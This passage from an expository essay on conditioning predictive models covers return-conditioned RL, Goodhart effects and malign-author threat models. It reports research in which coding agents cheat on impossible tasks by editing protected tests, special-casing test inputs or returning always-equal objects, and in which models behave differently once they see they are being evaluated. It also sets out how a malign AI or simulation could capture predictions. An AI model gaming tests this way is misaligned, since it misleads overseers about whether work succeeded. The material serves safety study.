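The manager runs the same risk by treating a quarter of tripled sales as a plan. The staff may have borrowed heavily and spent everything on one toy that became a craze. That wouldn't be dishonest, but repeating it would bet the branch's payroll, which the manager wanted to avoid but never mentioned, and it wouldn't bring back the craze.

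Models that condition on reward, such as the Decision Transformer described earlier, have this problem however much data they get. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) demonstrated it in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a game of three actions, which the recorded players chose equally often. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles, one of which pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Players had chosen the safe action in two-thirds of the games that paid 1 and this gamble in the other third. A model conditioned on a payoff of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages about −0.17. More records wouldn't help, because the model has already learned those proportions correctly. The problem occurs even though the target isn't improbable, since half of all the recorded games paid 1.

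Researchers could easily miss this, because the standard tests for such models were simulated robots and Atari games, where chance plays little part and a series of moves that worked once will work again. Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a model of this kind reliably reaches a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached reveals nothing about what the environment did beyond what the actions already reveal. A payoff that depends on dice fails this condition, because knowing that somebody won reveals how the dice fell.

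The proposed remedy, ESPER, conditions on the average payoff of a way of playing. One neural network sorts the recorded games into groups, and a second predicts what the environment will do next from the group labels. Training penalizes the first network whenever its labels improve the second's predictions, so the groups come to reflect the players' choices and not their luck. ESPER then labels each game with its group's average payoff and trains a model to predict actions from that label. In the worker's case, the gamble would be labeled −8 and the safe action 5, and no action would be labeled 10.

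The table gives each method's best average result, scaled so that 1 is the highest average any strategy could achieve. CQL is a conventional method that estimates how much each action is worth.

| Task | Conditioning on payoff | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three-action game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent who plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

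Other researchers have worked on the same problem. The subtitle of *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), "Separating what you can control from what you cannot", summarizes the principle. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) addresses driving, where the outcome depends partly on other road users.

To apply the principle without training anything, the manager can stipulate the plan, sample a few hundred quarters in which the branch follows it, and count how often sales triple and how often the branch goes bankrupt. This replaces the method of stipulating tripled sales and reading off the plan.

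### Mistakes about rare events

The gambling examples assume that the model's probabilities are correct. For rare events they usually won't be, because the training data contains so few examples. If one in 10,000 honestly reported quarters shows tripled sales, a training set of 10,000 such quarters has a 37% chance of containing no quarter with tripled sales, a 37% chance of containing one and a 26% chance of containing more. Those records can't reliably distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 50,000.

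Training also does little to correct such errors, because they hardly affect average predictive accuracy. A model that assigns a one-in-a-million event ten times its true probability increases its average loss by only about seven millionths of a nat per prediction.

Conditioning on an improbable target can turn a negligible error into the most likely result. Suppose the model mistakenly gives a one-in-a-million chance to a nonsensical quarter, in which sales triple while the branch is closed for repairs. If one quarter in ten meets the manager's target, about one in 100,000 of the quarters that meet it is nonsensical. If genuine quarters meet the target only once in 100 million, the nonsensical quarters that meet it outnumber the genuine ones 100 to 1.

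With a return-conditioned model, the user can even request a score higher than any in the training data. No recorded game reached such a score, so the model has no conditional distribution to learn. The theorem of Paster and colleagues doesn't cover this case either, because it applies only to goals that the recorded behavior sometimes reached. The model's output therefore depends on how its network extends the patterns it has learned. Chen and colleagues reported some success with such requests in the Atari game Seaquest. Extrapolation is most plausible where a higher score takes more of what good players already do. It is less plausible for a goal like tripling a branch's sales, which few branches could achieve by doing slightly more of everything.

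The grades that Cui and colleagues used in 2026 avoid the problem because they come from a fixed scale of five levels. A user who asks for the top level is asking for a grade that a grader has already given to real documents. However, the user can't use this scale to ask for something better than anything in the data.

### Extremal Goodhart

Aiming for an extreme target can also go wrong when the model's probabilities are accurate and luck plays no part. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. *Extremal Goodhart* is the version in which a proxy tracks what people care about over the ordinary range but not at extreme values.

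For example, sales staff who make 30 calls a day may well sell more than those who make 10. Someone who noticed this in the records might ask for a day with 3,000 calls. In an eight-hour day, each call would last under ten seconds, and nobody would buy anything. The relationship in the records was real, but it came from days when people still had time to talk.

Reported sales are also a proxy. Over the usual range, a branch that reports more sales has generally pleased more customers, but in the invented figures used earlier, most of the quarters that report tripled sales contain forgery. This differs from the case of the lucky gambler, who really does have the money. Goodhart's law usually comes up in discussions of optimizers, but conditioning on an extreme enough figure also leads to cases where the proxy is no longer reliable.

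### Suspicion of the condition itself

The risk that a model treats its observations as something a user typed, mentioned earlier, grows as the target becomes less probable. Suppose that one text in ten million is a true report of a branch that tripled its sales three years running, and that one in 100,000 is the same report invented by someone who wanted an answer from a language model. A good predictor would assign odds of 100 to 1 that the report is invented, before predicting how the branch did it. The rate at which people invent such reports therefore limits how improbable a target a user can set and still have the model treat the condition as true.

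Hubinger and colleagues expect training data to contain many prompts paired with the answers they produced, which makes this explanation more likely. Even a model that only predicts its training data might assign the highest probability to the text coming from a database of prompts, and continue it accordingly. They suggest removing prompts from the data or adding a condition that rules out such a database.

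The people a model simulates could become suspicious as well. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, someone runs a company by having a model repeatedly simulate an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might notice that his answers are steering a company, conclude that he is in a simulation and start answering differently. They say it isn't clear how he would react, and recommend conditions that would be plausible in real life.

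Current AI assistants, though not pure predictors, react to signs that a situation is artificial. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it, with and without an opening sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding the sentence reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

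Anthropic's audits of the related Mythos 5.2 give similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity connected its awareness of a test to something it chose to do. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. The direction of the change matters a great deal, since Fable 5.2 cheated less when told about the benchmark, while Mythos 5, in the AISI incident, often decided for bad reasons that the people it was attacking were simulated.

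### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, to see what the agents do. It adapts short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. Each task comes with a description of what the code should do and tests that check it. The researchers had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the description.

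In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong; for example, a function that should count two numbers has to report three. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second test requires a different answer to the same question. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original human repair or the unchanged program could pass.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten attempts, with a report of the failures after each. Their instructions put the description first and forbade changing the tests, so any pass means the agent broke its instructions. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that have to get a software project running when it can't run.

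The odds rule predicts that a model conditioned on passing will cheat every time, because honest work never meets the target and the likelihood ratio in favor of cheating is therefore infinite. To stay honest, an agent would have to give up on meeting the target.

Many agents cheated. GPT-5 did so on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, as the Claude models usually did. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that recognized the test inputs, or that counted how often the test had called it so that it could return different outputs for the same input. A few returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

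Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions. In the strictest version, they told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to fit the code to the test. The table also includes Anthropic's tests of two later Claude models, as summarized in *Reward Hacking*, which compare an ordinary prompt with one that warns against cheating.

| Agent | Impossible task | Cheating, looser or ordinary prompt | Cheating, stricter prompt |
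|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short problems, conflicting tests | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | Short problems, conflicting tests | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Software repairs, conflicting tests | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Software repairs, conflicting tests | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
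| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer's screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Instructions almost eliminated cheating in the first row, did little to reduce it in repairs to real projects, and in one case coincided with more cheating. Someone who tested a prompt only on short problems would have badly overestimated its effect.

Letting agents end the task by requesting human help worked better on the repairs. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option changes the target from "the tests pass" to "the tests pass, or the agent reports that they can't", which an agent can meet honestly. Repeated attempts raised cheating on these tasks from 33% to 38% on average across models. Hiding the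 tests nearly ended successful cheating, but the agents then did worse on the ordinary, possible tasks.

Newer agents seem much better at giving up. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven of the conflicting repair tasks. In 46 runs with no added pressure or permission, no agent edited a protected test. In 52 runs with a false message saying that somebody had authorized the edit, Sol made two edits and Gemini made one, which it undid on the next turn. These are small numbers, and Zhang counted only edits to the tests, so an agent that wrote special answers into its own code, as GPT-5 often did, would have counted as clean.

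Anthropic's broader tests of the model behind Fable 5.1 partly fit this picture. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

Models still have difficulty recognizing impossible tasks in other settings. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made tasks impossible by removing a required tool. The best model still carried on with 23.5% of them, and carrying on often used two to five times as much text as stopping early.

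### Prior or reward?

As with the insecure code described earlier, the cheating could come from the agents' training on rewards and not from the prior. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) measured the effect of such training directly, using gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that had already learned to reason at length. Training it in programming environments that rewarded cheating raised its cheating rate on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks from 3% to 38%. Versions first trained to follow a written set of rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation, also learned to cheat on the impossible tasks.

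Agents also cheat on tasks they could complete honestly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine learning tasks with a known shortcut that they were free to ignore. The agents exploited it in 57.1% of runs, often after recognizing that the result was invalid, and a prompt that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. So when agents cheat often on an impossible task, the impossibility may have little to do with it.

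The tests are therefore weak evidence about what a prior contains, but better evidence about how to word a target. A manager who asks for "a quarter in which sales tripled, or a frank account of why they couldn't" allows for an honest report that sales fell short, which a request for tripled sales alone would exclude.

### A milder explanation

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model may explain an improbable success by inferring different background conditions that would make it ordinary, rather than a sinister or bizarre cause. If a user conditions on astonishingly good research appearing today, the model might infer a world in which the whole field started earlier and has advanced further. Since such a world isn't all that improbable, the model should give little weight to much stranger explanations.

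One obvious background difference that could explain tripled sales is that the branch has only just opened. Suppose that one quarter in 1,000 comes from such a branch, and that sales triple in half of those quarters because the previous quarter had only a few days of trading. This would add about 5,000 honest successes per 10 million quarters to the earlier example and lower the share of forgery from 83% to about 45%.

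The manager of a ten-year-old branch learns nothing from those extra successes. If the manager adds the branch's age to the prompt, the extra successes disappear and forgery goes back to 83%. This conflicts with the earlier advice to add observations until the model stops predicting fiction, because each added detail may also rule out a harmless explanation. Leaving the background open is safer, but the answer may then not apply to the manager's branch.

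### Asking for less

The user can also choose a target that ordinary conduct often reaches. In the gamble example, suppose half the recorded workers took each action. Someone who asks for a payoff of at least 5 is advised to take the safe action ten times out of eleven and averages 3.8 by following the advice, while someone who asks for 10 averages −8.

Hubinger and colleagues propose a way to decide how much to ask of a model. The user lists conditions from most to least likely, measures the quality of the results at each step, and stops when they no longer improve. Beyond that point the results are already as good as the model can produce, so a more impressive request gains nothing and makes odd explanations for the result more probable. They worry most about the explanation that a dangerous AI wrote it.

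The procedure depends on accurate measurement. If the manager measures improvement by reported sales, the results will keep improving as forged reports become more common, and the manager will never reach the stopping point. An auditor would have to check the sampled quarters at each step. Luck can also make a plan look better than it is, so the manager needs to know how each plan does on average too.

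Large aims might be reachable in small steps. At 5% growth a quarter, sales triple in 23 quarters. If each step carries the 2% risk of forgery from the earlier example of slight growth, the chance of at least one forged quarter is about 37%. That is far lower than the risk when asking for tripled sales at once, but this approach takes almost six years and assumes the branch can keep growing at that rate.

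The drawback is greater for the most ambitious uses. The strictest form of the advice is never to ask a predictive model for more than a person would be likely to produce, however capable the model becomes. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning can extend this limit to anything that some conceivable group of people could do, and they regard anything further as essentially impossible to get safely by conditioning alone. Within that limit, the approach reduces the overall danger from AI only if some task makes a real difference to that danger and is beyond a model of typical human ability.

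The manager can also use the bound P(V)/P(T) to estimate the risk. If staff forge orders in 1% of quarters and the manager will tolerate 5%, the bound guarantees that limit only for targets the branch would meet at least one quarter in five, or about once every 15 months, without being asked.

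## Priors that contain dangerous agents

Every year, AI becomes a more likely explanation for an improbable success. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a machine. The same shift has since happened in mathematics. AI systems solved famous open problems in 2026, so a predictive model trained on that year's text would reasonably predict that an AI wrote the next such proof.

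Suppose that AIs write 1% of all documents, and that an AI's document is 1,000 times as likely as a person's to contain a proof of this kind. The odds rule then implies that AIs wrote 91% of the documents that contain such a proof. The 1% and the 1,000 both tend to rise as AIs write more of the internet and get better at mathematics.

Hubinger and colleagues saw an early sign of this inference in GPT-3.5. Given only the title "The future of AI", the model wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse. When the researchers added the words "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly below the title, it named "Sophia". The model may have answered "an AI writer" because the article read like an AI's work, or because AI writers typically put a line about authorship at the end. OpenAI had also trained this version to follow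 instructions, which could have made it more likely to name an AI.

### From an AI author to a malign one

An AI author is a problem if it is *malign*, meaning it pursues aims its developers never intended and would deceive people to achieve them. Suppose a user conditions the model on a complete solution to the alignment problem appearing within a year. Human researchers are very unlikely to produce one in that time, but a malign AI could publish a false solution that serves its own aims when people follow it. If a malign AI is the most likely source of the document according to the model, the model will output its prediction of what that AI would write.

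A model can predict text by a malign superintelligent AI even if its training data contains none. It only has to give some probability to such an AI existing, and conditioning on an achievement beyond human reach raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to make these predictions before anyone has seen a real AI of this kind.

They also argue that the model need not be very capable to be dangerous. A person of ordinary ability who tries hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write is a bad source of advice, and hundreds of such people could be a serious threat. But a weak model can include only the tricks it can work out, so its false solution would more likely be useless than an effective trap. The danger therefore starts below superhuman ability and grows as the model becomes more capable.

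### How improbable a target can be

Let m be the probability, according to the model, that a malign AI exists and controls what the user would see. Suppose that this AI would always produce the target. Let h be the probability that the target comes about without it, through people, luck or harmless AIs. The total probability of the target is m + h, so after conditioning

P(malign AI | T) = m / (m + h)

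The table takes m to be one in a million.

| Probability of the target without the malign AI (h) | Malign AI's share after conditioning |
|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One in a million | 50% |
| One in a billion | 99.9% |

Hubinger and colleagues describe m as a floor. A user who conditions on something less probable than m should expect the malign AI's output.

The earlier bound, P(V)/P(T), also applies here, with the malign AI's existence in place of forgery. Forgery fell far short of the bound's worst case because 95% of forged quarters failed to triple sales. An agent that knows the target and works to meet it would normally reach that worst case.

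This risk is small for the sales manager. Sales triple in about 0.06% of quarters, so if m is one in a million, the malign AI accounts for about 0.17% of the successes, compared with 83% for forgery. The floor matters for much less likely targets, such as solving a problem that a whole field has failed to solve.

The most doubtful assumption is that the malign AI would always produce the target. To do so, it would have to foresee what users will condition on, want to influence them and be able to. If its chance of producing the target is one in 1,000, its share in the table's middle row falls from 50% to 0.1%. But its share in the last row is still 50%, so the smaller chance lowers the floor but doesn't remove it.

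An agent also can't meet two incompatible targets, such as publishing its solution for the first time on both Monday and Tuesday. If users might condition on any of 1,000 incompatible targets, the agent's chances of producing them add up to at most 1, so the average is at most one in 1,000. This limit gives no protection when users condition on a broad target, such as a solution appearing somewhere at some time.

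The other inputs are hard to know. Nobody can look up the m that a model uses, and Hubinger and colleagues note that uncertainty about what other laboratories have built could make it quite high. But h includes the milder explanations described earlier, such as a world where the whole field started sooner, and may be larger than a user would guess.

For predictions about the future, m is the probability that malign AIs will exist by then. If that is 30% and the target otherwise has a one-in-1,000 chance, the malign AI's share is 99.7%. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predicting the future is safe if misaligned AIs were unlikely to exist anyway, and highly unsafe if they were likely. Unless users can make prediction safe even when misaligned AIs are likely, conditioning does not reduce the overall risk from AI, because it works only in cases that would have turned out well anyway.

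### Attempts to exclude the malign author

One way to break the connection is to condition on a world with fewer AIs. The user could stipulate a disaster that destroys chip factories, a collapse in supply chains or, in the most extreme suggestion, a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to keep working for a long time. The model must assign these events a reasonably high probability. These conditions make it less likely that anyone builds a malign AI later, but they can't rule out one that already exists and faked the reports of the disaster.

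The disaster also makes the condition less probable. If the disaster has a one-in-100 chance and the survivors then have a 10% chance of solving the problem, the honest route has a probability of one in 1,000, and an existing malign AI with m at one in a million has a 0.1% share. If the survivors' chance is only one in 10,000, the share rises to 50%. So the disaster is worth adding only if the extra time greatly improves the chance of honest success. The model may also assign nuclear war a much lower probability than the user does, and the user would then go below the floor without noticing.

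A model trained only on old text would assign a lower probability to a malign AI having already existed when that text ended, but it would be less capable because it would lack everything written since. The user could instead train on all the text and condition on something that didn't happen, such as a nuclear war in 2020. However, data that runs to 2022 contains plenty of evidence against that war, so the model might treat the condition as fiction, or as a sign that a deceptive AI had tampered with the records.

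Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns that its data never includes AI output, even though AIs exist in the world it describes. The model would be less likely to learn this if the filter let some AI text through, and nobody knows how to control exactly what a model infers about how people collected its data. Hubinger and colleagues raise another problem that they consider perhaps fatal. A superintelligent AI could persuade a person to write what it wanted, and that text would pass any filter for AI authorship.

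A different approach accepts AI authors and tries to make them aligned instead of malign. The user might stipulate that every major laboratory adopted a particular safe method of building AI. But the user must already know of such a method, and people could then use it directly. Conditioning adds only what would be hard to arrange in reality, such as closer cooperation between laboratories or much more testing. If the model assigns no probability to the method working, conditioning on reports of its success will raise the probability it assigns to mistakes or manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues consider this condition more useful as a backstop in case an attempt to exclude AIs fails.

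Short predictions leave little time for anyone to build a malign AI, but also little time for research. To get more research done, the user could divide a problem into parts and run many short predictions side by side. Feeding the output of one run into the next would undo the benefit of short predictions, because a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Running many predictions side by side also increases the total risk. If each run has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a malign AI's output, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 runs contains it.

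The runs might not be independent. If the answer to whether malign AIs are likely is already fixed in the model, then either all the runs are safe or none are, and adding more doesn't raise the risk. Taking the majority answer from similar runs could also help, as long as a single malign output can't do damage on its own.

Finally, the user could accept only output that a computer can check. This suits mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But nobody knows how to state most useful requests formally, including the manager's request for a sales plan that treats staff decently. Hubinger and colleagues add that the checking system may have flaws, especially if people also read the output. They mostly assume that reading what a malign superintelligence would write is fatal, so they prefer to avoid predicting one at all.

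Even aligned AIs cause trouble if they are predictors. If investors trade on a model's forecast of a share price, a prediction that the price will fall could cause a sell-off and come true. A model might learn to favor predictions that help bring themselves about, which would steer the world toward predictability rather than good outcomes. Training on historical data neither rewards nor discourages this, because the model's predictions never influenced that data. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AIs of any kind. Porby is less worried, arguing in the *FAQ* that even a short prompt usually contains enough information to determine what such a prediction should be, which leaves the model little freedom to choose.

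### Simulations and the universal prior

A malign agent could affect a prediction without existing in the user's world. A model might assign some probability to the hypothesis that its training data comes from a simulation whose operators can change what happens next. If that probability is high enough, the model will predict whatever the operators would most likely do under that hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem *anthropic capture*, after anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from an observer's place in the world.

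Better conditions don't solve this, because the operators of a simulation can make any condition hold inside it. The probability of a simulation therefore sets a second lower limit on the risk. Predicting the past doesn't reduce this limit, since someone could simulate the past too.

Whether a model considers the hypothesis that its data comes from a simulation depends largely on how it represents the source of that data. It would do so if it treats the source as unknown and searches over all possibilities, but not if it has learned to predict the output of one physical process, in which people write and a company collects the results. Training might never produce a representation of the simulation hypothesis, because prediction doesn't require one. But a sufficiently general search would include it as a side effect, and Hubinger and colleagues think that ruling this out with confidence will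 require tools for inspecting the model's internals.

The *Solomonoff prior*, or universal prior, is the extreme case of such a search. It covers every program for an idealized computer and gives a program of k bits a weight of 2^−k, so each additional bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict the next symbol, one combines the predictions of the programs that have been right so far, according to their weights. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program that takes trillions of years has more weight than a longer one that finishes in a second.

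*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that agents inside some of these programs would manipulate the predictions. Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a person will type.

1. An honest program might simulate our whole universe and pick out the person's keyboard. The laws of physics may take few bits to write down, but picking out the keyboard takes many.
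2. Other short programs simulate different universes. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, takes only a few bytes. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify a universe in which intelligent agents evolve, together with a rule for reading output from it.
3. Some of these agents work out that their universe is simple, that someone elsewhere may be using it to make predictions, and which part of it that person would probably read.
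4. The agents simulate our world and write accurate predictions to that part, which keeps their program's weight high. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they write one that serves their own aims.

The roundabout program can compete because its agents need to predict well only where they have something to gain. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favors a given group of agents, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies the agents' weight by 10^9 to 10^12, enough to offset 30 to 40 bits of additional program length. The agents can also work out which keyboard matters, whereas the honest program has to specify it. These figures are rough, and the argument is stronger evidence that the attack is possible than of how much weight it would have.

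One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the change adds no bits, because it follows from the agents' plans and isn't written into the program. Another objection is that agents with opposing aims would cancel each other out. But a single simple universe could outweigh the rest, or 100 equally influential groups could each act with 1% probability.

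The agents also face practical difficulties. They can't observe which part of their universe the program reads, although they could write to many likely places at once. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the prior is uncomputable, so no program can calculate it exactly. Strictly speaking, agents inside a program therefore can't use the prior or simulate anyone who does, and it is unclear how they would find the universes where people rely on it. People can't calculate the prior either, so the attack and the predictor it targets are both idealizations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists uncomputability as one of two well-known problems with the prior. The other is that its probabilities depend on the choice of idealized computer.

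Solomonoff prediction's mathematical guarantee may not protect against dangerous agents. If some program correctly describes the data, the total prediction error has a limit, so agents that keep giving false predictions soon lose their weight. But the guarantee doesn't determine when the errors occur, and one false prediction at a decisive moment might be all the agents need.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to give the argument some credence. The Solomonoff prior doesn't favor the hypothesis that the predictor is running on a computer in the world it predicts, although any real predictor is. Wyeth thinks this mistake might allow manipulation, but still has many reservations. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the argument depends little on the Solomonoff prior and that a more general one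 can replace it. If so, switching to a more realistic prior would not be enough to avoid the problem.

A language model does too little computation per token to simulate a universe, so the literal version of the attack doesn't apply to it. It could still represent the idea that it is in a simulation, as it represents other ideas from its training data. How much weight it would give that idea is an empirical question.

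### Whether a negligible share stays negligible

Porby argues that dangerous agents make up a negligible share of what a broad model produces. A footnote in the *FAQ* adds that language models don't sample from a universal prior over programs, so the number of possible programs with ruinous aims shows little about what the models output. It also notes that a story about a machine that seeks the worst outcomes is easy to produce, but random sampling would practically never produce the actual output of such a machine.

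Porby's standard for "negligible" was something like the chance of guessing a text from its cryptographic fingerprint. There are roughly 10^77 possible 256-bit fingerprints. If the chance were one in 10^77 and m were equally small, the floor would be too low to matter. Even for a target with a one-in-a-billion chance, the malign share would be about one in 10^68.

However, Porby's figure and m measure different things. Porby's figure is the chance that a random sample of the model's behavior is a dangerous optimizer. The floor depends on the probability the model assigns to the claim that a malign AI exists and would produce the target. A model trained on text about AI laboratories and their accidents could hardly assign this a value as low as one in 10^77. Such an AI seldom appears in random samples partly because most text is about something else, so its rarity there is no reassurance about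 requests for which it is the leading explanation.

Porby also estimates that a random sample is about as likely to be a perfectly aligned machine as one that seeks the worst outcomes, but counts a difference of 30 orders of magnitude as "around the same chance". Conditioning on work that only a superhuman author could produce removes nearly everything except these two machines. The outcome then depends on their relative probability, which Porby's estimate leaves almost entirely open.

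For ordinary requests, Porby's answer is much better. People write recipes and quarterly reports all the time, so h is large and a malign AI would account for almost none of them.

### Harmful characters in language models

Experiments have begun to show when language models imitate harmful characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an account they and others at Anthropic use to predict how AI assistants behave. In this account, a base model learns to imitate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional ones and AIs. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete the account is, since a model could also have aims that don't belong to any character.

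One of their examples closely resembles conditioning on a malign author. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and started its reasoning with a line about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with making paperclips, a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal that its training probably never rewarded. The opening line already implied a secret goal, so the result is weak evidence that Claude has one. It does suggest that when the context calls for a malign AI, a model will take the details from stories and essays about AI.

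The account also offers an explanation for *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. After they trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, it began, in unrelated conversations, to express desires to harm people or take over the world. According to Marks and colleagues, the training makes the assistant more like whatever character would write such code unasked, and that character is less likely to be competent and well-meaning. In a similar experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States had 38 states, as if it were the 19th century.

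The odds rule shows how a rare character could take over in this way. Suppose one in 10,000 of the available characters is malicious, and a malicious character is three times as likely as any other to produce each training example. Ten independent examples multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, and raise the malicious character's share to about 86%. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer evidence of malice. The model then doesn't become broadly misaligned, although the change of prompt may account for part of this, as noted earlier.

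*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether text about AI affects which character a model adopts. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total and included news articles, research papers and film plots about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

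The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions. In one scenario, it could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Some questions came from articles and had matching invented documents, while others came from textbooks and had none.

| Training text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
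|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. All four models then received the same training as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model with good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct bad behavior more easily when a model has already learned to represent it.

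This gives some support to the remedy of making aligned AIs more probable. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because the researchers removed text *about* AI, while the earlier proposal was to remove text *by* AI. Picking the better of two described actions is also much easier than behaving well during a long task, as the replays of the AISI incident showed. The improvement is also small compared with the range of possible targets. If good examples made malign AI authors five times less likely, m would fall fivefold, but a more ambitious request can easily lower h a thousandfold.

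### Explaining text without imitating its author

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without imitating people. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and the other would answer questions with probabilities that reflect uncertainty about which theory is right. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 proposal to separate facts from claims, described earlier, takes a similar approach.

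A language model conditioned on a complete alignment solution outputs the document. If the most likely author is a malign AI, the user receives an imitation of its work without warning. A user of Scientist AI could first ask how likely it is that a malign AI would be behind such a document, and stop if the answer is 50%. The 2025 proposal would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an AI agent's proposed action causes harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

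Scientist AI is more useful for judging ideas than for producing them. It estimates probabilities, so something else has to propose the proofs or sales plans it judges. If that is a language model conditioned on an improbable success, its proposals can again be what a malign author would write, and the user has to rely on Scientist AI to recognize the malign ones.

The search for theories could also run into anthropic capture. A component that considers a very wide range of explanations for its data may consider some in which somebody is simulating or manipulating that data. Its designers would have to decide how much prior probability to give such theories, and the data alone can't rule out a theory that has predicted everything correctly so far.

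## Optimizing a reward while staying close to the prior

A common way to train language models lies between conditioning and optimization. Developers reward the model's outputs and subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the base model. A manager who rewarded sales growth in this way might hope that sales would grow faster than under conditioning and that the penalty would keep the staff's conduct close to normal.

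### The prior reweighted by reward

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives to an output x, π(x) the probability that the trained model gives to it, and r(x) its reward. Training tries to maximize

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Moving another nat away from the base model improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than β.

The best π is the prior reweighted by exp(r/β). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof, essentially as follows.

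1. Written as a single sum, the objective is Σ π(x) [r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x))].
2. Since r(x) equals β ln exp(r(x)/β), the sum equals −β Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))].
3. The products π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) add up to some total Z. Dividing each by Z gives a proper distribution, π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.
4. The objective is therefore β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Training can't change the first part, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best choice.

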